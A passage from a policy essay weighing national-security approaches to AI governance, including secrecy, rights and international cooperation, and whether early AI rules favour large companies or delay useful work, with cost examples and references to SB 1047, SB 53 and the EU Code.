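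Governments can therefore keep single-incident definitions for developers and give themselves a separate duty to monitor gradual harm. Replacing the death and damage thresholds with a vaguer test would make the existing duties harder to enforce.

### What a national-security approach gains and loses

AI100, a long-running international study of AI, found in 2026 that governments increasingly treat AI governance as a matter of national security (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). One advantage of this approach is speed, since a new law could easily take years. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. OpenAI then limited an early preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could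 assess the model.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily judge such decisions. They may not know what officials found, why they trusted some partners and not others, or what a company had to do before a wider release.

Some secrecy is necessary, since a published list of the questions that reveal a model's knowledge of pathogens would help a terrorist. But a government could publish the decision, its legal basis and an expiry date, and let a judge or a parliamentary committee see the rest, so that the public would not have to take everything on trust.

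People's rights can also suffer. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security, so a person wrongly identified as a threat by such a system could not rely on the Act. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-assisted security services could suppress protest, one of the ways people keep power over the state. A government that uses surveillance to reduce the risk of a sudden catastrophe might thus contribute to a gradual one.

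Security agencies are used to looking for enemies, which makes them well suited to countering misuse of AI by terrorists or hostile states. They may be slower to notice a model that causes harm without anyone intending it. Their secrecy also makes it harder to cooperate with rivals on a shared danger. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, more than 20 countries signed an open letter in September 2026 calling on UN members to explore an international institution to govern AI, while Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it.

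Evidence can partly settle how much faster governments act in secret, but deciding how much privacy and openness to give up for that speed requires a value judgment. Voters can't make that judgment well if they don't know what their government is doing.

### Whether early rules protect large companies or slow useful work

SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that the same House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules meant to restrain them. Woollacott's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* quotes Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, as calling the UK's emphasis on existential risk "misguided" and asking policymakers not to hold back the rapid adoption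 of beneficial AI.

Fixed costs are one reason rules can favour large companies. If audits and safety reports cost $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 10% for one with $50 million. The smaller company might have to raise its prices or leave the market.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the laws exempt the smaller company from most of these costs. At California's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same $5 million would be 1% of revenue. The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk rules, but the drafters of its Code expected them to apply to very few companies.

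This is a good reply for now, but it will become weaker as computing gets cheaper, because a start-up might eventually be able to afford a training run above today's compute thresholds. Legislators could raise the thresholds, but that might exempt models that are still dangerous. Informal measures can also favour established companies. When officials limit a new model to trusted partners, a start-up that isn't one of them has to wait while its larger competitors use the model.

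In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a flexible, principles-based UK regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development. Flexibility would help the regulator keep up with the technology, but it would also give companies more to dispute, and large companies can afford more lawyers and lobbyists.

The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence of regulatory capture. Several large developers opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if they had expected strict rules to protect them from competitors. OpenAI's later support for a stronger reporting duty is harder to interpret, because it followed the Hugging Face attack.

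It is also too early to measure how much the rules slow useful work, since SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026. The EU Code suggests 20 business days for outside testing, but this may delay a release by less than that because a company can do other work in the meantime. Even a short delay could lead to deaths if the model would help doctors detect cancer, but it might also give testers time to find out whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.
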